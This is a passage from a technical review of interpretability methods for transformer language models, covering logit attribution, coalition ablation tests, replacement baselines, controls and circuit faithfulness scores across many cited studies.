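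But components that reach 90% of the net can account for much less than 90% of the activity. In the example, three components reach 9 of the net 10, yet the other 37 supply 19 in favour and 18 against. The positive contributions total 280% of the net. The net count is also unreliable when support and opposition nearly balance. If the net were 0.1, either of the two large components would be 40 times as large, and the count would be one. Oskin's restriction to confident predictions makes this less likely. He also cites a warning from other researchers that dividing by a signed total at every step of a path through many layers can make a ranking no better than chance.

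The positive count better measures how widely a token's support is spread, because it does not change when unrelated components oppose the token more strongly. The absolute count measures how much activity has to balance to produce the net, which matters for ablation. If the opposition is 20 times the net, weakening every opposing contribution by 5% doubles the net. An ablation that slightly changes thousands of later components could therefore change the logit a lot, even if none of those components is among the 53. Much of the change may cancel, but a net count cannot show whether it does.

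The count also depends on the unit. Oskin counts each of a head's 64 channels separately, and counting whole heads instead lowers his median from 53 to 24. Confident predictions also involve fewer components than uncertain ones. Figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare. For example, *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that a conventional model spreads its prediction of "than" after "The cat is much bigger" over about 1,200 contributors. That figure lies between Oskin's net and positive counts, but it is hard to interpret without knowing the denominator and the unit.

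Training can also change how many components share in a prediction. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) counts how many attention heads a model must keep to preserve 90% of the logit difference between two answers when the rest are ablated. Models with sparse attention generally needed fewer heads than ordinary ones. This count measures something different from a share of an attribution sum, because the kept heads run without the others.

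### Are losing tokens outweighed or suppressed?

The opposing total is large, so models might contain circuits that suppress particular wrong answers. Oskin looked for such circuits in six models, including GPT-2 small. For each model, he collected 100 pairs of positions in ordinary text where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different next tokens. He could then compare the components' contributions to a token's logit where the model predicted that token and where it predicted the other one.

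The 16 components that most strongly supported a token where it won still supplied between 48% and 73% of that support where it lost, depending on the model. The net contribution to the losing token stayed positive in at least 95% of pairs. The token lost because the contributions to the winning token were larger, by a median of three to five logits.

Oskin also compared the loser with another token from the model's top 50. The ratio of opposing to supporting contributions differed by at most 0.02 between the two tokens in every model. Removing the eight components that most opposed the loser raised its logit by about as much as the same operation raised the other token's. He concludes that this opposition is a by-product of how the residual stream stores and moves information, and that it applies to every token.

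In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu, Jin and colleagues found a clear case of suppression with a different kind of prompt. They tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall the fact ("Apple") or copy the false statement ("Google"). It ranked the copied answer above the fact in 96% of prompts.

The researchers then attributed the margin between the two answers to attention heads. Most late attention layers favoured the copied answer, by up to about 1.4 logits in a single layer. Two heads, one in each of the last two layers, accounted for 70% of the attention contributions that favoured the fact. Each attended to "Google" in the first sentence and lowered its logit by about 1.1, rather than raising the logit of "Apple". These same two heads lower the score of "Mary" in the IOI task. Ablating both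 reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, and multiplying their attention to "Google" by five raised the share to about 50%.

Differences between the two studies help reconcile their findings. The prompts of Ortu and colleagues contain the wrong answer, so a head can attend to it and lower its logit, whereas Oskin's ordinary text may not contain the losing token. Oskin also removes eight components at a time, which covers at most eight of a head's 64 channels, so his test could miss suppression spread across the whole head. A reduction of about one logit would also be hard to detect in an opposing total several times larger than the net. Oskin's result is therefore good evidence against a special circuit for every losing token, but weaker evidence against heads that suppress copying. Even in the study by Ortu and colleagues, suppression rarely decided the outcome, since the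 copied answer usually won.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results of Ortu and colleagues in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model completes correctly without the false statement, but the replication found that GPT-2 small ranked the fact first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. The replication used a corrected set.

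Changing the wording had almost as large an effect as changing the two heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", GPT-2 small gave the fact in 49.8% of prompts, up from 5%. The original format had made copying unusually easy. Multiplying the two heads' attention by five in the question format left only 175 copied answers among 4,329 prompts, but in more than 1,300 prompts the model gave neither the fact nor the copied answer. This supports the view that the heads suppress the copied token without promoting the fact, because suppressing one answer can let any other token become the top prediction.

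The two heads mattered less in other subject areas. More than half of the original prompts concerned vehicles or computers, where a product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". Multiplying the heads' attention by five made factual answers the majority for vehicles, computers and telecommunications, but copied answers still outnumbered factual ones in every other category.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head with a large contribution to the margin, and it favoured copying. Switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. They could not tell whether the prediction depends on more heads in this model or whether the heads' direct contributions to the logits leave out much of their effect.

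## How is a coalition ablation test run?

In a coalition ablation test, the experimenter uses attribution to predict how the margin will change when several components are removed together, then removes them and measures the change. The removal is needed because direct contributions describe only the intact model, so they cannot show how much a prediction depends on a group of components.

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions* describes the general task as learning an estimator that predicts the effect of ablating any subset of a model's components. A linear estimator gives each component one score and adds the scores of the ablated components to predict the effect. DLA provides such scores without learning, and the test checks whether they predict the effects of actual ablations.

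### The procedure

For a single prediction, the test has six steps:

1. Fix the prompt, the position and the rival. Run the intact model and record its top token, the rival (by default the runner-up) and the margin M between them.
2. Compute D_j, the DLA to that margin, for every component j. Use the normalisation scale from the intact run, and check that all the terms and the constant b add up to M.
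3. Choose a coalition S.
4. Predict the new margin by subtracting the coalition's attribution sum from M.
5. Ablate every member of S in one run, and let all other components recompute.
6. Measure the margin between the same two tokens again, and compare its size and sign with the prediction.

The prediction in step 4 is

predicted margin = M − (sum of D_j over S)

This gives the flip rule, which is to predict a flip when the sum of D_j over S exceeds M. Scott states the rule for single components and extends it to coalitions, where it was right in about 75% to 83% of cases.

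Size and sign are separate results. A prediction of −0.1 is close to an outcome of +0.1, but the flip rule fails because the signs differ. When the prediction is 4.0 and the outcome is 1.0, the flip rule succeeds because both are positive, even though the outcome is 3.0 lower than predicted.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, write the error as an explicit term:

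actual margin = M − (sum of D_j over S) + residual

This equation is true by definition, because the residual is whatever the prediction misses. The components add up only if the residual is small, and Li and colleagues stress that an additive residual stream doesn't guarantee this. They also leave the final normalisation out of their contributions, so their residual includes the effect of its scale as well as any recomputation by later components.

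Step 5 is easy to get wrong in code. To remove one head, the program must zero that head's slice of the stacked results before the layer multiplies them by its output matrix, which mixes the heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that zeroed a slice of the layer's output after the multiplication, which removes part of every head's output rather than all of one head's. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way for the 144 heads correlated at only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two methods had no head in common among their five most important.

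Huang's code tests that the intervention zeroes only the requested slice and that removing the intervention restores the original output. Units in the last feed-forward block provide another check. No component runs after them, so zeroing a coalition of them must change the margin as predicted, apart from the effect of the final scale.

The ablation should also cover the same positions as the attribution, so a strict test removes the coalition only at the last position, as Oskin and Li and colleagues do. Ablating a head at every position also removes what it wrote at earlier tokens. The result is still informative, but the attribution sum does not predict the effect of removing those earlier outputs.

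### When a third token takes the lead

The flip rule compares two tokens, but a removal can put a third ahead of both. Suppose the logits of "Mary", "John" and "the" are 12.0, 9.0 and 8.5, and a coalition supplies 5.0, 2.4 and 1.0 of them:

| Token | Intact logit | Supplied by the coalition | Predicted logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 12.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| John | 9.0 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| the | 8.5 | 1.0 | 7.5 |

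The coalition contributes 2.6 of the 3.0 margin of "Mary" over "John", so the rule predicts that "Mary" stays ahead. But after the ablation, "the" has the highest logit. The coalition had contributed 4.0 to the margin of "Mary" over "the", more than the whole margin of 3.5.

To predict such cases, the experimenter applies the rule to every possible rival, which takes only one extra readout. They subtract the coalition's contribution from each token's logit and find the highest result. After the real ablation, they should record whether the original token, the named rival or a third token had the highest logit.

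On some prompts, another token outranks both names even before any ablation. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three models with about a billion active parameters on four tasks, including the IOI task. One of them, the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, scored the right name above the other name on 99.6% of IOI prompts, but ranked it first among all tokens on only 58.6%. On about 41% of prompts, tokens such as function words or punctuation outranked both names. An ablation could reverse the order of the names on those prompts without changing the top token. To test for flips, the experimenter can leave those prompts out or measure the margin from the token that came first.

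### Three quantities that can differ

The test involves three totals, each of which requires different runs:

- The attribution sum is the total of D_j over the coalition, measured in one run of the intact model.
- The sum of single effects is the total of the falls in the margin when each member is ablated alone, which takes one run per member.
- The joint effect is the fall in the margin when all members are ablated in the same run.

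Comparing the attribution sum with the joint effect tests linear attribution, that is, whether the components' contributions in the intact model add up to what the model loses when they are all removed. To test for interaction, the joint effect is compared with the sum of single effects, which shows whether removing the components together has the same effect as removing each one on its own and adding the results.

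An invented model with four components shows that these are different tests. Components A, B, C and D contribute 1.6, 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3 to the margin, which is therefore 3.0. D runs after A, and its contribution rises to +0.5 whenever A is missing. There is no constant b and no change of scale. The runs give these results:

| Removed | A | B | C | D | Margin | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
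| Nothing | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 3.0 | – |
| A | 0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 1.6 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| C | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The attribution sum of A, B and C is 3.3, which exceeds the margin of 3.0, so the rule predicts a flip, with a new margin of −0.3. In the real run, the margin falls by only 2.5, to +0.5, and the answer stays the same. Linear attribution overestimates the drop by 0.8, the size of D's response. But the single effects of 0.8, 1.2 and 0.5 also total 2.5, so the test shows no interaction. D responds the same way to the loss of A whether or not B and C are present, so A's single effect already includes that response.

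Other coalitions in the same model give different results:

| Coalition | Attribution sum | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A and D | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| B and C | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

For A and D, attribution correctly predicts the joint effect, but the single effects do not, because the single effect of A includes D's response and D cannot respond when it is also removed. For B and C, all three quantities agree because no other component responds to their removal. Passing either test with one coalition therefore doesn't guarantee passing it with another.

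Both tests can also fail together. Suppose D responds only when A and B are both missing. Then the single effects are 1.6, 1.2 and 0.5, which match the contributions exactly and total 3.3, but the joint effect of removing A, B and C is still 2.5. Ablating components one at a time would not reveal D's response.

### Why measure the margin?

Oskin points out that an ablation also changes the final scale, which moves the logits of all tokens together. The part of this movement that two tokens share cancels in the margin between their logits, but it would remain in a simpler measure, the fall in the predicted token's own logit.

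Oskin removed increasing numbers of top contributors from several models and checked how often the raw logit and the margin disagreed about the direction of the effect. The rate depends on how many components he removed, so he gives the median and the worst case:

| Model | Disagreement, median | Disagreement, worst |
|---|---|---|
| Oskin's own model | 3% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5% | 17% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 30% | 40% |
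| GPT-2 small | 39% | 45% |

In GPT-2 and OLMo-2, the damage measured by the raw logit also sometimes shrank as more components were removed, which never happened with the margin. In GPT-2, removing the components that contributed most to a token's logit tended to raise that logit, so the ratio of the measured fall in the raw logit to the predicted fall was negative.

Oskin measures the margin between the predicted token and its strongest competitor, so the prediction flips exactly when the margin reaches zero. This holds only if the competitor is whichever other token is strongest in the rerun. Testing an attribution sum requires the same competitor before and after the ablation, so it is best to record both the margin against the rerun's strongest competitor and the margin against a fixed one.

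In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) recommends the correct token's raw logit as the main measure, ahead of accuracy and loss. However, a large drop in this logit may barely change the loss. In the same study, ablating nine heads in Pythia 1B lowered the correct token's logit by 3.00 on average but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu concludes that the heads are important for the correct token and that later layers largely repair the rest of the distribution.

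A simpler explanation is that the competing tokens' logits fell by nearly as much as the right token's. The loss is log Z minus the right token's logit, where Z is the softmax denominator. If the logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by 0.05, log Z must have fallen by 2.95. Accuracy dropped from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the heads mattered for some texts, but the three-logit fall greatly overstates the damage.

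Accuracy can miss large effects. In OLMoE, Xu ablated five heads chosen to match the S-inhibition heads of the IOI task. The average margin between the names fell from 3.95 to 0.95, but the share of prompts where the right name ranked first rose by 0.6 percentage points. In another task, the model must complete text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating five heads in OLMo 1B cut the gap between valid and invalid endings by 1.98 logits but lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

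Huang describes the same problem with accuracy at both ends of the scale. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, so its confidence could fall a long way before accuracy changed, and it got 0% of a set of addition problems right, so accuracy could not fall. Huang instead used the log-probability of the right answer, which still varies in both cases. Like the margin, it doesn't change when all logits shift by the same amount, but it depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary through log Z, so an attribution sum for two tokens doesn't predict it.

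Accuracy also makes it hard to test for interaction because, unlike a margin, it can't rise above 100%. In a third task from Xu, a model reads where two people live and must name the right city for one of them. Ablating any one of five heads in Pythia 1B raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points, so the single effects add up to at least 65 points. Ablating all five together raised it by 37 points. Accuracy started at 49% and could rise by at most 51 points, so the joint effect had to be smaller than the sum of the single effects, whether or not the heads interact.

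A fall of 1.0 in the average margin could mean that every prompt lost 1.0, or that a tenth of them lost 10 and the rest didn't change. The number of flips helps distinguish these cases, so a full report includes both the average margin and the number of flips.

### What should the controls be?

Removing any large set of components can damage a model, so the experimenter needs to compare the result with the effect of removing a random set of the same size. In Oskin's model, removing the 128 top contributors changed nearly all predictions, while removing random components changed at most 5% at every set size he plotted.

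Random sets are also too easy a test of the flip rule. Their attribution sums are usually small, and a rule that always predicted "no flip" would have been right on at least 95% of Oskin's random sets. Coalitions whose attribution sums are near or above the margin are a harder test.

A stricter control ablates random components, taking the same number from each layer as the coalition does. In another task, Xu's models continued sequences such as the days of the week. The five heads selected in OLMo 1B were all in the first layer, and ablating them lowered accuracy by 80.5 points. But ablating five other heads chosen at random from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average over ten draws. Most of the damage therefore came from losing any five heads in a layer that handles the raw input. The first draw alone gave a drop of 40.7 points, which exaggerated the difference between the selected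 heads and the others in the layer.

The result for OLMoE's name movers is much clearer. Ablating five of them lowered accuracy on the IOI task by 18 points, while ablating control sets from the same layers lowered it by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.1. Xu reports this as a 34-fold difference, but the ratio is unstable because the average control effect is close to zero. A gap of about 3.4 control standard deviations is a better description.

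Standard deviations can also mislead when there are few controls. Xu's study of co-activation used five random sets as controls in each test. On natural text, ablating ten heads in OLMo 1B raised the loss by 1.44, which was 36 standard deviations above the controls. On synthetic text, ablating five heads in the same model raised the loss by 1.85, which was only 1.8 standard deviations above the controls. Xu notes that the figure of 36 is so large mainly because the five controls in that test happened to have nearly equal effects.

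Huang avoids this problem by counting the control sets that match or beat the chosen set, adding one, and dividing by the number of controls plus one. With five controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Huang drew 1,000 control sets, and none matched the five selected heads, which gives a p-value of about 0.001.

Huang could use 1,000 controls because they required no new runs. The program had already ablated each head alone, and it averaged those single effects for every set of five. The selected heads averaged 0.412 nats (the unit of natural log-probability), compared with 0.029 for random sets and 0.051 for layer-matched ones. These figures support a claim about single effects, but a claim about a joint effect needs joint ablations as controls.

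Li and colleagues ran such controls in Pythia-410M. Their prompts contained 200 copies of the letters B and C, and they measured how much the margin between two fixed answer words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. Ablating 1 to 12 selected heads at once removed 66% to 92% of that change, depending on the order of the letters. Layer-matched sets of heads, drawn 120 times for each run, removed 2% to 7% on average.

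### Separate prompts for choosing and testing

If an experimenter ablates hundreds of heads and picks the ones with the largest effects, some will have been picked partly by luck, and their effects will probably be smaller on new prompts.

The usual remedy is to choose the coalition on one set of prompts and test it on another. Huang chose heads on 100 copying prompts and tested them on 100 others, and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both sets (a rank correlation of 0.974). *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, uses 256 IOI examples to choose the coalition and 256 to test it.

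This works only if the two sets contain different texts. Li and colleagues used separate batches, but three of their four letter orders allow only one prompt for each number of Bs, so for those orders the second batch repeated the first. They therefore tested the same heads on new pairs of counts, such as 25 and 175 Bs, and the heads still removed 61% to 84% of the movement. Xu's co-activation study chose and tested its groups on the same 2,000 texts, so its effects may be somewhat too large.

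If the experimenter instead chooses the coalition by attribution, the D_j values come from the intact run, so the choice does not use the outcome of the ablation. The experimenter can therefore test the prediction fairly on the same prompt, but the result applies only to that prompt.

The choice of coalition becomes circular if it depends on whether the answer flips. For each prediction, Oskin removes the top contributor, then the top two, and so on until the answer changes, which takes a median of 13 components in his model. This is a good way to find the smallest number of top contributors whose removal changes the answer. But every coalition found this way flips the answer by construction, so it cannot test the flip rule.

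### How to choose the coalition

Ranking components by attribution suits a test of attribution because it produces coalitions with large predicted effects. In the twelve models from other developers that Oskin tested, the number of top contributors whose removal changes the median prediction ranged from 8 in OPT-125M to 64 in Mistral 7B, counting single units and channels rather than whole heads.

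The ranking should keep the signs of the contributions. Ranking by absolute size mixes components that raise the target token's logit with components that lower it, and removing the latter can raise the logit. Oskin compared rankings by dividing the fall in the target's logit by the average change in all other logits. With 16 components removed, this ratio was 5.1 for the signed ranking, 2.9 for the absolute ranking and 3.0 for a ranking by activation strength.

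However, ranking components by attribution favours late layers. In GPT-2, 67% of the components that together supply 90% of the net contribution are in the last quarter of the layers. Early components that act through later ones are rarely selected.

Choosing by role can include them. Xu selected heads by what they attend to, such as the previous token or one of the names. In Pythia 1B, ablating the heads in layers 1 to 7 that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy on the IOI task by 82 points. But a role that matters in one model may not matter in another. In OLMo 1B, ablating the heads with the same role raised accuracy by 6 points.

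Testing roles together can also reveal effects that don't appear when they are tested separately. Ablating Pythia's name movers alone raised accuracy by 7 points, and ablating its S-inhibition heads alone lowered it by 33. Ablating both groups lowered accuracy by 53 points and moved the average margin from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model scored the wrong name higher on average.

A third method is to find heads that are active on the same texts. In the co-activation study, Xu recorded each head's largest attention weight at one position in each text, and marked the head as focused when this weight was above the head's median. Xu then used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each head's state predicted every other head's, grouped strongly linked heads, and selected one group to ablate in each test.

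Ablating each of the four groups in ordinary (dense) models did more damage than ablating random sets, although one group of 25 heads passed only weakly. The group from OLMoE failed. Xu had found it by separately analysing a subset of texts that the model routed through similar subnetworks, and the links on those texts were clearly stronger than chance. Yet ablating its 22 heads lowered the loss by 0.65 on those texts and by 1.25 on the others, while ablating random sets lowered it by only 0.08 and 0.20. Heads can be active together because they respond to the same input, whether or not they help the prediction. Xu therefore uses co-activation to propose a coalition and ablation to test it.

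The last option is to search for a coalition by its joint effect. Li and colleagues used attribution to shortlist 192 of Pythia-410M's 384 heads, then single-head interventions to reduce these to 48. They built the set one head at a time, testing every candidate at each step together with the heads already chosen. A set scored higher if ablating it removed the effect of the letter counts and if replacing its outputs with those from the other count reproduced that effect. Out of a maximum of 2, the sets found by this search scored 1.41 to 1.88 across the four letter orders, while sets of the same size chosen by the heads' separate effects scored 1.29 to 1.87. The search was better in all four cases, by 0.02 to 0.17, so ranking heads separately lost only a little useful information.

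Even when a coalition scores well, other coalitions might also pass the test. *CircuitKIT* compared six selection methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by keeping the components each method chose and zeroing the rest. The method that scored perfectly had no heads from the known IOI circuit among its top heads.

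## What should replace a removed component?

The earlier examples removed components by setting their outputs to zero. This makes the arithmetic easy, but a component doesn't necessarily output zero when its output isn't useful. An attention head's weights always sum to one, so it still writes some mixture of what it reads, and later layers learned to work with that output during training. An experimenter therefore has to choose what to replace a component's output with, and the attribution sum has to measure contributions relative to that same replacement.

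### Four replacement values

Researchers mostly use one of four values:

| Method | What replaces the output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | How much depends on everything the component writes? |
| Mean ablation | The component's average output over a set of reference texts | How much depends on what it writes for this text in particular? |
| Resampling | Its output on another text | What happens if it responds to the wrong text? |
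| Optimal ablation | The constant vector that does the least damage | How well can the model do without information from it? |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

The average depends on the reference texts. For the IOI task, Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with the same sentence templates but three different names. A name still comes next in those prompts, so the averages keep that information but not which name is correct. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) therefore recommend zero ablation for researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for those who only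 want to know how it picks the right one.

Miller and colleagues illustrate the difference between resampling and zeroing with a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection appears unnecessary under resampling, which leaves this information unchanged, but necessary under zeroing, which destroys it. Three automatic search methods based on resampling had seemed to make mistakes on this model. When Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to test single connections and scored them against the connections that matter under resampling, all three got perfect scores.

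*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduces optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the intact model's, averaged over a task. Li and Janson find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. A replacement deletes information about the input, and it can also "spoof" later layers by inserting false information, such as a signal for the wrong name. They argue that only the damage from deletion reflects the component's importance.

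The best constant does no more damage on average than any other replacement chosen without regard to the input, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average over possible constants. Li and Janson attribute all damage beyond this minimum to spoofing. But the best constant minimises the loss over a whole task, so it may not minimise the change in the margin on a given prompt. It also depends on which other components are missing, so it has to be optimised separately for each coalition.

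### Matching the baseline

Let c_j be the vector that replaces component j's output d_j, and let C_j = (c_j · w) / s be its contribution to the margin. With the final scale fixed and no response from other components, the replacement lowers the margin by D_j − C_j. The prediction for a coalition S becomes

predicted margin = M − (sum of D_j − C_j over S)

With zero ablation, every C_j is zero and this is the earlier formula. With any other method, leaving out C_j makes the prediction wrong even if no other component changes its output. Suppose heads A and B from the first invented model, which supply 2.0 and 1.5 of a margin of 3.0, have average outputs that would supply 1.6 and 0.3:

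| | Head A | Head B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution on this prompt | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Contribution of the average output | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Predicted fall under zero ablation | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Predicted fall under mean ablation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Zero ablation should move the margin to −0.5 and flip the answer, while mean ablation should leave it at 1.4. An experimenter who ran a mean ablation but predicted −0.5 would find the margin 1.9 higher than expected. This would look like self-repair, even though no other component had changed its output. Head A also matters more than head B when contributions are measured from zero, but less when they are measured from the mean.

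The correction should be small for the name movers in the IOI task, because an average over many names favours neither "Mary" nor "John". The correction should be large for the first-layer head that Janiak and colleagues found, which favours "bottom" over "top" on almost any text and contributes almost nothing once its mean is subtracted.

With resampling, C_j depends on which text the experimenter draws. Averaged over many draws, the prediction is the same as for mean ablation, because the readout is linear once the scale is fixed. The measured effects of the two methods can still differ, because later layers are nonlinear.

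### How far do the methods disagree?

Li and Janson compared the methods on single attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. Their reference was counterfactual ablation, which takes each replacement from the same sentence with random, distinct names. They measured how far each ablation moved the model's predictions from the original ones:

| Method | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) |
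|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Resampling | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, resampling did nearly six times as much, and mean ablation did three times as much. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from the counterfactual method. These figures measure damage to the whole output distribution rather than to the gap between the two names, so they may overstate how much the methods disagree about that gap.

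*MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, found no such advantage when it used optimal constants to choose circuits, the sets of components and connections that should reproduce a behaviour. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, circuits chosen with optimal constants had an average distance of 0.30 from the full model's behaviour, compared with 0.29 for means and 0.03 for counterfactual values. But *MIB* evaluated every circuit with counterfactual values, which favours circuits chosen with those values. It also learned the constants separately, whereas Li and Janson had learned them together with the circuit.

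The choice of replacement can change which attention head appears most important. A small 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B tested which head drives an internal feature that responds to repeated words. Zeroing head 3 in layer 12 lowered the feature's activity by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activity by 7%. Mean ablation had the largest effect when applied to head 2, raising the activity by 14%, although zeroing that head had changed almost nothing.

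The experimenter attributed the result to zero being an unnatural output. But head 3's average output may support the feature on every text, in which case zero ablation correctly detected a constant influence. Either way, the result does not show that head 3 gives the feature information about whether a word is repeated. It covers only one layer of one model and concerns a feature rather than a prediction.

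### Large effects and small effects

Oskin found much closer agreement between replacement methods. Removing the components his attribution method selected changed 81% of predictions when zeros replaced them, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. He explains that a large contribution disappears whichever replacement is used.

The matching formula supports this. If a component contributes 4.0 and its average output contributes 0.15, the formula predicts a fall of 4.0 under zero ablation and 3.85 under mean ablation. If the component contributes only 0.2, the predicted falls are 0.2 and 0.05, a fourfold difference. This helps reconcile Oskin's result with Li and Janson's ratios, which describe the median component, because most components probably matter little for the IOI task. Oskin's percentages also count only flips, which can hide differences in size.

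Other studies of large effects agree with Oskin. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated circuits in five models on six tasks and found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy drops from zero and mean ablation. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model saw examples of addition in which every answer was one too high, and learned to add the extra one. Ablating a set of heads reduced its accuracy on this altered task to 0% and raised its accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacements were zeros, means or the heads' outputs on matching ordinary sums.

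The choice of replacement value had a weaker effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which tries to identify GPT-2 small's backup heads. These heads matter mainly when other heads are missing. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave a detection score of 0.603 when replacing them with zeros and 0.753 with means, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking them by their effect when other heads were also missing gave scores between 0.941 and 0.974 across all four replacement values tested.

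### When only a few components remain

The choice of replacement matters far more when an experimenter keeps a small set of components and replaces everything else. In Oskin's model, the kept components preserved the prediction in 33% of cases when the others were replaced with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Zeros do better because they also remove the large total of opposing contributions, so the predicted token's logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

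The number of replacements matters too. If each replacement moves the margin by 0.001 compared with setting the component to zero, 13 replacements move it by at most 0.013, but 46,000 can move it by 46.

Zeroing sometimes lowers accuracy more than mean ablation does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) kept small sets of connections in models of several sizes. Zeroing the other 71% to 95% lowered accuracy to below 0.4% in models with at least 410 million parameters, while mean ablation left accuracies of 14% to 68% across the models. Oskin zeroes components at only one position, which leaves the rest of the text intact and may explain why zeros did less harm in his test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the choice of replacement also affected whether circuits did significantly better on the range of inputs used to find them. This advantage was significant in every model under resampling,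 but in none under mean ablation.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits by replacing the other connections with values from altered prompts. Under mean ablation instead, two circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00, while a third still scored 0.92. The results suggest that the choice of replacement matters more when a larger share of connections is removed.

These tests often report a faithfulness score, the percentage of the full model's margin that the kept circuit reproduces. The published IOI circuit originally scored 87%. Miller and colleagues showed that reasonable changes to the test can push its score above 100% or below 0%. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and averaging over more reference prompts gave higher ones. Averaging each prompt's percentage also gave a higher score than dividing the circuit's average margin by the full model's. Some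 prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's margin is close to zero.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared four IOI circuits. A score of 1 means that the circuit's average margin equals the full model's, after correcting for the margin that remains when everything is ablated:

| Circuit | Mean | Resampling | Optimal |
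|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The last three names refer to automatic search methods. The Edge Pruning circuit scores furthest from 1 under mean ablation and closest to 1 under resampling, so which circuit looks best depends on the replacement. A circuit with a good average score can also differ from the model on individual prompts. Under mean ablation, the published circuit scores 0.956 but reproduces only 15.2% of the model's wrong answers.

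### Does the model still work normally?

Replacing many components may put the model in a state that never occurs on real text, so its output may reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions move internal vectors away from their natural distribution. Sometimes this is harmless, because the change doesn't affect what later layers compute. In "pernicious" cases, the change activates pathways that the model doesn't use on natural inputs.

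Removing the same number of random components rarely changed Oskin's predictions, so the number of missing components cannot explain the flips. This answers only part of the objection, because random components usually contribute little, and removing them may also disturb the model less.

Li and Subramani's results show another limit of random controls. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating random sets of the same size and type. The extra loss averaged 56% of the original accuracy for circuits of heads and blocks found with one of their two attribution methods. Ablating circuits from other tasks did almost as much damage, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. A comparison with random sets therefore cannot show whether ablation damaged one task's mechanism or components that many tasks need.

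Means and resampled values are more realistic than zeros, but they can still put the model in an unnatural state. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), replacing a name mover's output with its mean took one head outside its natural range on 8% of IOI prompt pairs and another on 40%. Values that are realistic individually can also be unrealistic together. If one head's replacement comes from a text about Susan and another's from a text about Peter, later layers receive signals that may never occur together. Taking all replacements from the same text avoids this conflict, but they can still conflict with the components that were not replaced.

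A natural-looking vector also does not guarantee that the model uses its normal mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four models. The pathways were inactive on all the unmodified test prompts, but some interventions activated them. In a pronoun task, two common measures of distance from natural vectors did worse than chance at identifying which successful interventions depended on these pathways.

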